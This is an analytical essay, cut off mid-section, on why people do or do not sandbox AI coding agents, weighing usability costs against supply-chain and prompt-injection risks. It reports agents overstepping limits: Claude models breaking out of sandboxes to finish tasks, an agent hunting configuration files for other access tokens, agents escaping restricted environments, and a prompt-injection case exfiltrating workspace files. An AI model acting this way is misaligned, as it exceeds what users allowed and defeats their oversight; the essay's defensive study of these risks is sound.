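# Usability costs and the sandboxing of AI agents

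## AI agents, isolation and what it means for usability to be the limit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, change files and send messages as well as answer questions. Isolating an agent means running it inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. Many sandboxes for agents are available, often for free, but plenty of people still run agents without one. A common explanation is that sandboxes get in the way of work. If that is right, better-designed sandboxes should fix most of the problem, but if something else holds isolation back, people won't use those either.

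A developer might ask a coding agent on a laptop to fix a project that no longer builds. The agent reads the error message, concludes that a library is missing and installs it with the package manager, which also fetches everything the library depends on. One of those dependencies contains a few lines of an attacker's code. When the build starts, that code reads the developer's SSH private key and sends it to an address on the internet. Anyone who holds the key can log in to servers and push code under the developer's name. The agent did roughly what a person would have done. The attacker's code could read the key because the build ran with the developer's permissions.

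A closely related attack reached a real machine in March 2026. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a malicious release of litellm, a library for calling models from different providers, on the public registry of Python packages. A plugin running inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, depended on litellm and pulled in the release. From then on, a hidden file ran every time Python started. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain unrelated to the real project. The attack was discovered because a bug made the file trigger itself repeatedly until the machine crashed.

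### How an agent comes to hold its user's rights

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use in a loop of planning, acting, looking at the result and adjusting. In a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Claude model only produces text. A program around the model, called the harness, detects when that text is a tool request, applies the permission rules, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

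Operating systems give rights to user accounts, so a command that the harness starts on a laptop runs with the rights of the user's account, as does every program that command starts. According to Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code, the harness in manual mode asks before its own file tools touch anything outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the account can. Users also have a lot of code to approve. *Sandlock*, a 2026 proposal for a lightweight Linux sandbox, bases its design on the observation that agents routinely run code that no human has read, including commands the model wrote, scripts from package registries, build steps and plugins from third-party marketplaces.

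Some of the trouble comes from simple mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from an internal log in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job on the cluster with the most similar name. Other trouble comes from overreach, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. One agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have also broken out of a sandbox to finish what they had been asked to do.

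In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or an email, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox that contains a message telling it to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. The poisoned dependency in the opening case is ordinary malicious code and doesn't need to fool the model. The agent ran the command that installed it.

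### Where the boundary lies

Isolation is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing why an agent turned hostile. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary and considers the reason immaterial. Forms of isolation differ in where they put the boundary, and the example of the stolen SSH key is a fair way to compare them.

The lightest form of isolation is an operating-system policy. Every program gets its files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can attach rules to a program and refuse requests that break them. macOS has Seatbelt built in for this, and bubblewrap and Landlock do similar work on Linux. Any programs it launches inherit the same rules. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, package managers and test runners therefore stay inside the same limits as the agent that launched them, according to OpenAI's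 *Sandbox*.

A policy of this kind would protect the key, but indirectly. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can write only inside the project folder but can read nearly the whole computer, so the malicious dependency can read the key. The network rule prevents the theft by sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that admits only approved domains. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out again. A user can also forbid reading the home directory, but has to know that this is necessary.

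Claude Code's built-in sandbox also wraps shell commands but not MCP servers, the separate programs that give an agent extra tools. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that these run unconstrained on the host unless the user puts all of Claude Code inside a boundary. The litellm malware arrived through an MCP plugin, though in a different product.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files and a separate list of running processes. The build cannot read the SSH key unless someone has put it in that view. But containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let hostile code escape, and the build can access anything inside the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's own credentials.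 gVisor is one remedy for the shared kernel. It places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. According to *Sandlock*, this reduces compatibility and adds overhead for build tools.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code has to get out through the program that runs the virtual machine before it can touch the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts fast and runs one workload. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built Firecracker to combine the hardware-backed separation of a virtual machine with something like the size and agility of a container. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the same arrangement on a developer's own computer, with one microVM for each agent. The outcome for the SSH key is the same as with a container, but the isolation is much stronger. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than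 containers but does not include Seatbelt in that ranking, because the comparison depends on which attacks one has in mind.

A disposable virtual machine exists for one task, and its owner then deletes it along with every change made inside it. Deletion removes anything an attacker leaves on the machine, such as the backdoor that the litellm malware tried to install, which was meant to keep running after the package was gone. It doesn't help if an attacker has already copied a key, and it can't undo what the agent did elsewhere, for instance in a shared code repository.

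A program inside any of these walls may use anything it finds there. Under capability isolation, a program instead starts with no rights and receives unforgeable rights to specific resources, such as permission to read one folder. Agent products have adopted parts of this idea. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine. The machine holds a short-lived credential for that session only, and a proxy outside the machine attaches the user's real one and rejects branch deletions. A malicious dependency that searches the machine finds little worth stealing, but it can still abuse anything the session is allowed to do, such as pushing bad code to any branch the session can update.

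### The host and the data inside

All these boundaries are good at protecting the host, meaning the laptop and the keys, mail and photographs on it. They are not as good at protecting what the user puts inside the sandbox. An agent has to see source code to repair it, and it may need a database password to run the tests and a network connection to fetch packages.

Prasakis distinguishes the sandbox's "south" boundary with the host, which keeps malware off the laptop, from its "north" boundary with the rest of the world, which stops data inside the sandbox from leaking and protects strangers from the agent. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that found and chained together several vulnerabilities, reached the internet from a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

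A sandbox can isolate an agent from the host machine and still let data escape over the network. Anthropic describes such a case with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which ran code in a virtual machine and could contact only approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own API, because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that rejects any request without the virtual machine's own session token, and it now regards approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable there.

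Keeping data out of an agent's environment is more reliable than guarding it there. The cloud version of Codex makes a user's secrets available while it installs dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work, which it does offline by default. This is a sensible defence against a misled agent, but it seems weaker against a malicious package, because installation code runs while both the secrets and the network are available.

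### What isolation costs the person who uses it

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". The usability cost, or friction, of a security measure is the time and attention it takes from users and the function they lose because of it. There are several kinds of friction, and they respond to different remedies.

The first difficulty is setup. Anthropic rates the effort of setting up its own options from minimal, for the built-in shell sandbox on a Mac, to high, for a virtual machine. Even the built-in sandbox can be awkward to set up. On recent versions of Ubuntu Linux, the user has to install two packages and then write a security profile, because the system's default policy stops bubblewrap from working. With a container or virtual machine, the user may also have to configure a shell, install tools and log in to accounts inside it.

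After that, each task takes some extra effort. The user copies a file across the boundary, or opens a port so that a browser on the laptop can display a website running in the sandbox. The sandbox can also interrupt the user at moments they did not choose. For example, when a command tries to contact a new domain, Claude Code's sandbox produces a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

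A sandbox also blocks some work outright. Docker, the standard tool for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox. In the first design of Cowork, the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up left the whole product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent out and kept only its code execution inside. Designers often reduce such blockages by giving up some protection. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. Finally, a sandbox can slow work down, because a virtual machine takes time to boot or file operations take a little longer.

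The size of these usability costs depends on how the user would otherwise work. For someone who approves every command by hand, a sandbox that lets routine commands run without approval saves time, and OpenAI presents its own sandbox this way. Someone who works in bypass mode, where the agent acts without permission prompts, already has no interruptions for a sandbox to remove.

### When isolation pays, and for whom

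Loosening a binding constraint changes the outcome, while loosening other constraints does not. A bakery with one oven and idle bakers, for example, won't make more bread by hiring. Anyone who calls friction the binding constraint on isolation is therefore predicting that people would isolate their agents if doing so were easier, and that other changes would achieve little while it stayed hard.

Three things other than usability could be the limit: agents may need the files, accounts and connections that a sandbox would withhold; users may never have thought about sandboxes; or the harm may fall mostly on other people. Harm to others is easy to underrate when the example is one developer's key. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (August 2026) warned of malware that steals developers' credentials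 and spreads by compromising further packages. It had reached over 1,300 package versions, and the affected packages had a combined two billion downloads a month. Most of the people exposed to a worm like that had no say in how the first victim's machine was set up.

A simple condition shows how the candidates differ. Isolation pays its user if

r·p·L > S/N + c + q·b

The left side is the harm that isolation avoids on an average task, where p is the chance that a task causes harm, L is the loss to the user when it does, and r is the share of that harm that isolation prevents. The right side is the usability cost per task. S is the cost of setup, spread over N tasks; c is the effort, interruptions and delay on each task; q is the share of tasks that the sandbox blocks; and b is the loss from each blockage.

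As an invented example, suppose that r is 0.8, p is 1 in 2,000, L is $2,000 and c is $0.33. Suppose setup costs $240 over 600 tasks, and the sandbox blocks 5% of tasks, at $10 per blocked task. The benefit is then $0.80 a task. The cost is $0.40 for setup, $0.33 for effort and $0.50 for blocked work, or $1.23 in total, so a user who compares the two leaves the sandbox off.

| Invented case | Benefit to user, per task | Cost to user, per task | Result |
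| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting figures | $0.80 | $1.23 | Unused |
| No setup cost | $0.80 | $0.83 | Unused |
| Blocked tasks fall from 5% to 2% | $0.80 | $0.93 | Unused |
| Both improvements | $0.80 | $0.53 | Used |

Neither improvement is enough on its own here, so a designer who made only one might wrongly conclude that friction was never the problem. The result also depends heavily on the number of tasks, N. Someone who runs 60 tasks instead of 600 pays $4 a task for the same setup.

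If each incident also costs other people $2,000, the total benefit of isolation rises to $1.60 a task. That exceeds the original cost of $1.23, so isolation is worth having even without a better sandbox. It still goes unused, because the user who pays the $1.23 receives only $0.80 of the benefit. Making that user liable for the whole loss would change the decision, even if the sandbox became no easier to use. The two improvements in the table would also change it. In this example, then, neither friction nor the misplaced loss is strictly the single binding constraint. Which matters more in practice depends on the real values of these quantities, and p is particularly hard to know. With the starting costs, a user who estimated p at 1 in 1,000 would adopt the sandbox, and one who estimated it at 1 in 2,000 would not.

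The access an agent needs mainly affects r, the share of harm the sandbox prevents. If the agent must hold the sensitive data and a working connection to do its job, r falls, and below 0.53 even the convenient version in the last row is no longer worth using. Withholding that access keeps r high but raises q, the share of tasks that fail.

All of this assumes that someone makes the calculation, at least roughly. In Prasakis's small, informal survey, 60% of the respondents who did not use a sandbox said they had never considered one. People who have never considered a sandbox don't make the calculation, so cutting S or q to zero changes nothing for them unless the sandbox is already on when they start work.

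## The view that friction decides whether isolation is used

On this view, most people who run agents without a sandbox do so because sandboxes are a nuisance. The case comes from usable security, the field that studies why people follow, ignore or get round security measures. Laid out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Security is a secondary task. People sit down at a computer to do something else.
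2. They have only so much effort to spend on security.
3. Isolation uses up some of that effort every day, while its benefit is rare and hard to see.
4. So people find a way round the isolation, or never turn it on.
5. A boundary that people have gone round protects no one.

If every step of this argument is right, the technical strength of a sandbox matters less than whether people can tolerate using it. The early steps are fairly sound. The last two are true only under certain conditions, which many agent sandboxes don't meet.

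### Security as a secondary task

An early version of this view appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists psychological acceptability as the last of its eight principles for designing protection. Under this principle, the interface must be easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly. The mechanism must also match the user's own picture of what needs protecting, because a user who has to translate that picture into "a radically different specification language" will make errors. Agent sandboxes often require this kind of translation. A developer who wants the agent to fix the build but stay away from the SSH keys has to express that as a list of folders, domains and ports.

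Another of the eight principles, however, adds friction. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access unless someone had granted it, partly because people notice a wrong refusal quickly and may never notice a wrong permission. This is good security engineering, but it blocks legitimate tasks that need access nobody foresaw.

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, roughly half of them from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people across that company and a construction company. Users saw many security mechanisms as laborious and unnecessary, an overhead on their real work.

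The same research also limits how far the premise holds. Most users were security-conscious as long as they saw a need to be. At the construction company, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, people handled their own passwords impeccably. So people can still do a secondary task, and a developer who has just seen a colleague lose a cloud account may put up with a lot of inconvenience.

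### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits of complying that they had experienced or expected for themselves, and those they perceived for the company. People comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance falls. Beautement and colleagues call this allowance the compliance budget and want managers to treat it like a financial budget, because it can limit what any set of security measures achieves.

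Once people have used up their budget of effort for security, they can take on a new measure only by dropping an old one, even if the new one takes little effort. A simple dislike of effort doesn't explain this. A developer who has already approved two login requests and replaced an expired access token this morning may refuse a sandbox that they would have tolerated on its own.

Seventeen interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how large the budget is, or whether people have a single budget for effort rather than a separate tolerance for each kind of annoyance. The threshold also moves. Beautement and colleagues argue that organisations can change where employees think it lies, if they understand how employees make these decisions. I'd therefore call the budget "limited" but not "fixed", and nobody can say how many minutes a sandbox can take up before people decide it isn't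 worth using.

### Herley's arithmetic

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research went further and argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who refuse security advice are usually right to. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack.

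Herley's real example is phishing. At the time, about 0.37% of users fell victim each year, so at ten hours of clean-up per victim, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take a user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss to phishing. Herley then valued the time of 180 million American internet users at twice the minimum wage, or $2.6 billion for an hour from each of them. At that rate, the daily minute would cost $15.9 billion a year, against $96 million for the victims' clean-up time.

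The general rule is that advice is worth following only if

ΔCost < Δp·H

where ΔCost is the effort it takes, Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. The adoption condition for sandboxes has the same shape. Security experts tend to talk about H, the worst case. Users live with p·H, the average, which for phishing was about 270 times smaller.

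Users also rarely see the benefit. Browsers show a certificate warning when they cannot verify a site's identity, and Herley concluded that practically all the warnings users saw were false alarms from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. Phishing sites mostly had no certificates and so triggered no warning. *The Role of Learning and Risk Perception in Compliance* (Gonzalez and Sawicka, 2003) models the erosion of compliance as instrumental conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour strengthen or weaken it. On this model, compliance with a sandbox would tend to erode, because users notice each harmless command it blocks but usually don't know which dependency would have stolen a key.

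The same arithmetic can be applied to agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer without a sandbox has a 2% chance each year of an incident that takes 100 hours to fix. The expected loss is two hours a year, or about 29 seconds per working day. A sandbox that prevented all such incidents would save time overall if it added 20 seconds of work a day, but not if it added a minute. The acceptable delay is longer than in Herley's examples but still short.

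Part of Herley's argument is about who bears the loss. American banks in 2009 covered almost all the money that customers lost to online fraud, so a careful customer was mostly saving the bank's money. A freelancer whose cloud credentials leak can't count on a similar guarantee, and so has more reason to take care. An employee whose agent leaks the company's credentials is closer to the bank customer, because the loss falls mainly on the company.

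Two of the view's main sources also disagree about how well users judge risks. Herley thinks users judge them better than the experts who advise them. Adams and Sasse found that users' ideas about threats were often wildly inaccurate. One employee thought a stranger would have little chance of guessing a password like a wife's maiden name. Herley's evidence for good judgement is largely that people ignore the advice and mostly come to no visible harm, which is also what one would see if they had never thought about the risks.

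For agents, Adams and Sasse seem closer to the truth than Herley. In Prasakis's survey, nine of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox for agents said the benefit did not seem worth the effort, which is almost exactly Herley's reasoning. Many more said they had never considered using one.

### Ways round, and what they leave

People get round security that obstructs them. Staff who had to change their passwords every month told Adams and Sasse that they wrote them down or chose easily guessed ones. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Half used a series of linked passwords, such as name1, name2 and name3. One person used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong.

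Adams and Sasse think that someone who has had to evade one rule thinks less of the rest and evades them more readily. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security policies, also points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

The step from there to "protects no one" is weaker. Saltzer and Schroeder write in a footnote that mistake-preventing mechanisms which users can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection", but they mean protection against a systematic attack by another user. In the same footnote they call such mechanisms very useful for preventing mistakes.

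How well a sandbox protects against an agent depends a lot on who can turn it off. If the agent can, the sandbox does little once an attacker has taken over the agent, though it may still stop an honest mistake. If only the user can, the sandbox works for as long as it stays on. The argument is right about sandboxes that people abandon, but it is too pessimistic about those they only loosen, because many workarounds are partial. A developer who gets frustrated and gives the sandbox access to one more folder has exposed that folder, but the SSH keys are as safe as before.

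### When a sandbox costs a feature

Friction can also keep isolation out of use before any user has refused it, because developers may expect users to refuse it. Alhindi and Hallett (2025) report in *Playing in the Sandbox* that fewer than 1% of software packages directly use the sandboxing tools that operating systems offer developers. For one possible reason, they cite interviews about how 13 expert Linux users choose and abandon applications.

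The interviewers told participants that the study was about multitasking, so that nobody would feel obliged to sound interested in security. Of the 12 people who gave usable answers about losing interest in a new application, half cited a missing feature. Five participants had abandoned an application they already used because it lacked a feature, in most cases after an update removed it. Only one person mentioned security, unprompted, as a reason to stop using something.

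Participants also relied heavily on plugins, which many sandboxed app stores ban. Together they named 73 plugins, and six of the eight participants who used code editors had added plugins to their editors.

Eight of the eleven people asked called "security reasons" a good reason for a developer to remove a feature, and none called it unacceptable. Yet they said they would accept the new version in only about three cases in ten, compared with about half for removals in general. Six people took the phrase to mean that there had been a breach or a flaw. Three wanted the developer to explain the flaw, and one asked why nobody had warned him. A sandbox usually removes features as a precaution, so a developer who explains the change honestly may still look careless.

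Developers have good reason not to sandbox an application if they foresee that the sandbox will forbid a feature and that some users will move to a competitor because of it. The users who stay would gain a protection they never asked for. As a result, users have few sandboxed applications to choose from, even if they would have liked one.

The sample was only thirteen people, and most of their reactions to lost features were guesses about hypothetical cases. Still, the interviewers hid the topic, which makes the answers more believable than those from a survey that asks people whether they care about security. Eight of the participants wrote code, so the group also resembles the people who use coding agents. MCP servers are agents' equivalent of plugins, and users would probably react the same way to a sandbox that broke them.

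### Why agents might make it worse

People buy agents to save time. Every minute lost to a sandbox reduces that benefit, and an agent that stops to wait for its user is much less useful.

Agents also act far more often than people do. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session and the sandbox wrongly blocks 1% of them. If each of the three blockages takes two minutes to resolve, the user loses six minutes. A person who ran 30 commands by hand in the same time would meet a blockage about once every three sessions. The agent's user also has to work out what it was doing, since they probably weren't watching. If they left it running overnight, they can lose the whole night's work to one blocked command, and they will be tempted to use bypass mode the next evening.

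This view is plausible, but it assumes that a person has to deal with the blockage. The compliance budget is a limit on human patience, whereas an agent that gets an error message can try another command, and if that works the user may never hear about it. Agents can also write the configuration files that make sandboxes tedious to set up. The danger is that the command an agent tries next may take it out of the sandbox, as has already happened with Claude models trying to finish a task. Whether agents raise or lower the usability cost therefore depends a good deal on how the harness handles a blocked action and whether the sandbox holds when the agent tries to get around it.

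### Costly security that people accept

One objection is that people put up with tiresome security when they have to, such as changing passwords on schedule and carrying badges. If employers required sandboxes, friction might no longer affect whether people use them.

A written rule doesn't seem to be enough to make people follow a security measure. Herley cites Beautement and colleagues' finding that employees routinely ignore orders to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable drives. Technical enforcement is better at making people take the required action, but they can still do it in a way that defeats its purpose. The staff who had to change their passwords every month did so, but they also wrote them on notes.

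Phones are a better example for the objectors. *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) describes how mobile platforms made it normal to give rights to each application instead of to the user, despite concerns about the usability of permissions. But phone users had little to give up, because mobile systems never had the plugins that desktop users depend on. Compulsory isolation seems to last when the machine enforces it and people can still get their work done inside it. If an employer forces agents into a virtual machine that can't run the company's tests, people will probably run the agents somewhere else.

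The other objection is that all this evidence concerns effort that people notice. Checking a web address takes attention every time, but a sandbox that someone else has set up and that rarely blocks anything may take none. If so, the friction view supports using such a sandbox.

Developers who build their own agents get different amounts of help with isolation depending on whose tools they use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of controls on AI systems in use, reports that Anthropic supplies its shell tool as an interface only and leaves the sandbox to the customer. For its tool that operates a computer's screen, Anthropic offers an example container, but the customer is still responsible for isolation. OpenAI's kit for building agents includes a ready-made isolated environment with its own files, shell and installed packages. If friction decides whether isolation is used, agents built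 with Anthropic's tools should run without it much more often than agents built with OpenAI's kit, even among developers who understand the risk equally well.

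## The view that isolation can be built in and go unnoticed

People who hold this view can accept the friction view's account of human patience and still deny that isolation has to use any of it up. They think sandboxes annoy people because of two design mistakes. Vendors leave sandboxes off by default, so using one takes a decision and some setup. Vendors also put the boundary where ordinary tasks keep crossing it, so people run into it all day. A sandbox that was already on, and that routine tasks rarely touched, would hardly inconvenience its user.

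This case is stronger for agents than for passwords because a sandbox can save users time. The usual alternative is a permission prompt before each risky action, and there is much less reason to ask about a command that can't do damage outside the project. As an invented example, suppose a developer answers 50 prompts a day at ten seconds each, which takes a little over eight minutes. A sandbox that removed 84% of them would leave eight prompts and save seven minutes. The developer would save that time even if no attack ever came, which answers Herley's complaint that users put effort into security every day and hardly ever see the benefit. In the adoption condition, c becomes negative, so the sandbox can be worth using even for someone who puts the risk at zero.

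### A shell that asks only at the edge

Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandboxed shell that fixes the boundary in advance instead. If the agent has to install a missing library to repair a build, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The agent issues the install command, and Claude Code runs it in the sandbox at once, without asking.
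2. Writes inside the project folder succeed and writes elsewhere fail.
3. Network traffic goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested domain against the approved list.
4. If the domain is new, the user gets a prompt and can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. After a permanent approval, installing from that registry raises no further questions.
5. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent looks at the error and may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. That request needs the user's approval.

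The network rule, which stops a program from sending out a stolen key, depends on the file rule. Without the file rule, a hostile program could plant a backdoor in the system and use it to bypass the proxy.

Most of the time saved comes from the first step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also has a mode with exactly the same file and network limits in which every command still goes through the normal approval rules. The limits therefore remove no interruptions by themselves; the interruptions go away because Anthropic trusts the limits enough to stop asking for approval.

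A boundary of this kind also has an advantage over a list of approved commands, because it limits what a command can do regardless of the command's name. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company had let users list commands that could run without approval, but the lists were often too broad. Even `find`, which looks like a harmless file search, gave the agent more power than users wanted because it can also delete the files it finds. Cursor could have written far more detailed lists, but it chose a sandbox instead.

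### What the 84% measures

Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, the best-known figure supporting this view. The figure comes from use inside the company, according to Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the launch post. Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well and can ask its builders for help, so other users may see a smaller reduction.

About five in six of the old prompts disappeared, presumably because most of the actions behind them needed nothing outside the project folder and the approved domains. This is good evidence for the claim about badly placed boundaries, because people had been answering many questions about actions that a fairly simple rule could have contained.

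It is much weaker evidence that the sandbox goes unnoticed, because a count of prompts leaves out other kinds of friction. An administrator can set Claude Code to block unapproved domains without asking and can turn off the option to retry outside the sandbox. Both settings reduce prompts but can leave the agent unable to finish a task. In the invented example, a single blocked command that took the developer ten minutes to resolve would cancel the day's seven-minute saving. The remaining prompts may also take longer to answer than the ones the sandbox removed, since they concern actions that reach outside it.

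The fall in prompts shows that people were interrupted less, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how many the old prompts would have caught.

The sandbox is convenient partly because it doesn't cover everything. Besides MCP servers, it leaves out Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules. It also leaves out hooks, which are commands that a user or project sets to run automatically at certain moments. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop.

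For that reason, Anthropic does not consider the sandboxed shell sufficient on its own for fully unattended runs. It offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that puts all of Claude Code behind the same kind of boundary, including hooks and MCP servers. The user first has to list every folder and domain that Claude Code needs, including its temporary files and the servers that handle sign-in. The sandbox that people can turn on and then ignore therefore covers only part of Claude Code, and someone who wants to leave the agent working overnight needs a version that takes more effort to set up.

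### What other coding agents report

OpenAI makes the same argument for Codex. Its default mode lets the agent edit files and run routine commands inside the project, with network access off, and the agent asks for approval when it needs to do more. OpenAI says this reduces approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated prompts, but gives no figure. However, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by OpenAI researchers (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), says the default mode "requires frequent human approval" and gives this as a reason to have a second agent answer the prompts.

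Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, so the two figures can't be used to rank the sandboxes. By both measures, a sandbox removes a large share of the interruptions but leaves a noticeable number.

Some of the remaining interruptions come from how the parts of the system interact. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user complained that the agent still asked for approval before contacting apache.org, although that domain was on the default list of approved ones. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem. The list controlled which connections could leave the sandbox while a command was running, but Cursor decided whether to ask the user before the command ran. The model had requested general network access without being given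 the list, and Cursor treated the request as an attempt to go beyond the sandbox. This looks like a needless prompt that better engineering could remove, as we would expect if isolation can be built in and go unnoticed.

In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC wanted to stop using Cursor's sandbox "because so many things fail there which wastes time", but to keep the lists of approved commands and sites. JenC had often seen the agent write Python scripts to edit files because it treated normal edits as blocked by the sandbox. The agent worked around the obstacle without prompting the user, as the optimists hope, but JenC still noticed because the workaround took time. This is one person's account, without a record of which operations failed, but counting prompts would not detect the problem it describes.

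A sandbox can also block routine steps. Zed, a code editor whose agent is sandboxed by default, forbids the agent to write to `.git`, the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, but saving a commit requires writing there. Cursor has a setting that allows Git writes without approval, and its current defaults protect only certain parts of the folder, including the scripts that Git runs automatically. An agent that could change one of those scripts might get its own code run outside the sandbox when the developer next used Git. Protecting only parts of the folder lets routine work continue, but someone had to learn which files inside `.git` were dangerous.

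Docker makes the strongest promise, advertising that users of its microVM sandboxes can give directions, step away and return to finished work with "No interruptions". It gives no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible because Docker runs Cursor's agent in bypass mode by default and relies on the virtual machine for protection. The same documentation also shows a drawback unrelated to prompts. The sandbox picks up only the Cursor settings stored with the project, not the user's personal settings on the host, so an agent that a developer has spent months adjusting may behave differently inside it.

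### Who does the noticing

OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex for its own staff, for whom it wants everyday work to feel frictionless. Administrators add known development folders to the area where Codex may write. They approve the domains staff need, block a site for sharing pasted text, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex may run certain read-only commands, such as listing code changes awaiting review, outside the sandbox without approval. Staff can't override the central requirements. OpenAI also logs how often the network rules block a request or prompt for approval, and uses the logs to find where the setup still needs tuning.

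An employee in this arrangement may hardly notice the sandbox, because colleagues are paid to manage it. If an administrator spends 20 hours on the configuration for 500 developers, that is 2.4 minutes per developer. A freelancer who needs the same result has to spend the 20 hours alone, or accept the vendor's defaults and the failures that come with them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives everyone the same advice, which is to fix the boundary first if too many mundane actions need review, for instance by adding a narrowly chosen scratch folder. Vendors can choose defaults that suit the average project, but they can't know where a particular project keeps its files.

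Isolation that users don't notice can still cause problems for their employers. Companies that assessed Claude Cowork found that their security-monitoring software could not see inside the virtual machine that confined Claude, so the whole agent appeared as one opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a security team rejects a product for this reason, the isolation has had a usability cost, even though no developer ever saw a permission prompt.

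### A session on a separate machine

A cloud session runs the agent on a remote machine instead of the developer's computer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) explains how one works. The developer describes a task in a browser, and the system copies the project's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and configures internet access according to the developer's settings. The agent then edits the code, runs the tests and checks its work. It puts the changes on a separate branch, and the developer can open a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main code.

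The agent has to communicate with GitHub, but it never holds the developer's GitHub credential. Git inside the machine logs in to a proxy with a credential that is valid only for limited purposes. The proxy checks that credential and then the operation itself, for example by confirming that a push goes to the branch set for this session. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request. It would reject a malicious dependency's push to any other branch, even if the attacker's code had full control of the machine.

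Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django who had early access, described this as "effectively a sandboxed instance" of Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off. Of these products, it probably comes closest to isolation that nobody notices. Anthropic rates the setup effort as none, apart from a subscription and a connected GitHub account.

A less obvious advantage is that the developer can approve the agent's work when reviewing the pull request. Programmers commonly review changes before merging them anyway, whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and they see the finished change instead of 50 separate commands. The review won't reveal everything the agent did along the way, such as a file it sent to an approved domain.

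The arrangement suits work contained entirely in a repository. If the tests need a database on the developer's laptop or a device plugged into it, the cloud machine can't reach them unless the developer configures extra connections. Anthropic had a similar problem locally with Cowork. The company first kept MCP servers inside the virtual machine, then moved them out, partly because updates to the machine broke them and partly because some had to communicate with programs on the host.

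### Choosing a file as permission to use it

Older research found a way to give a program precise rights without asking the user any security questions. When someone double-clicks a spreadsheet, they show which file they want to open and in which program, so the system can treat the double-click as permission.

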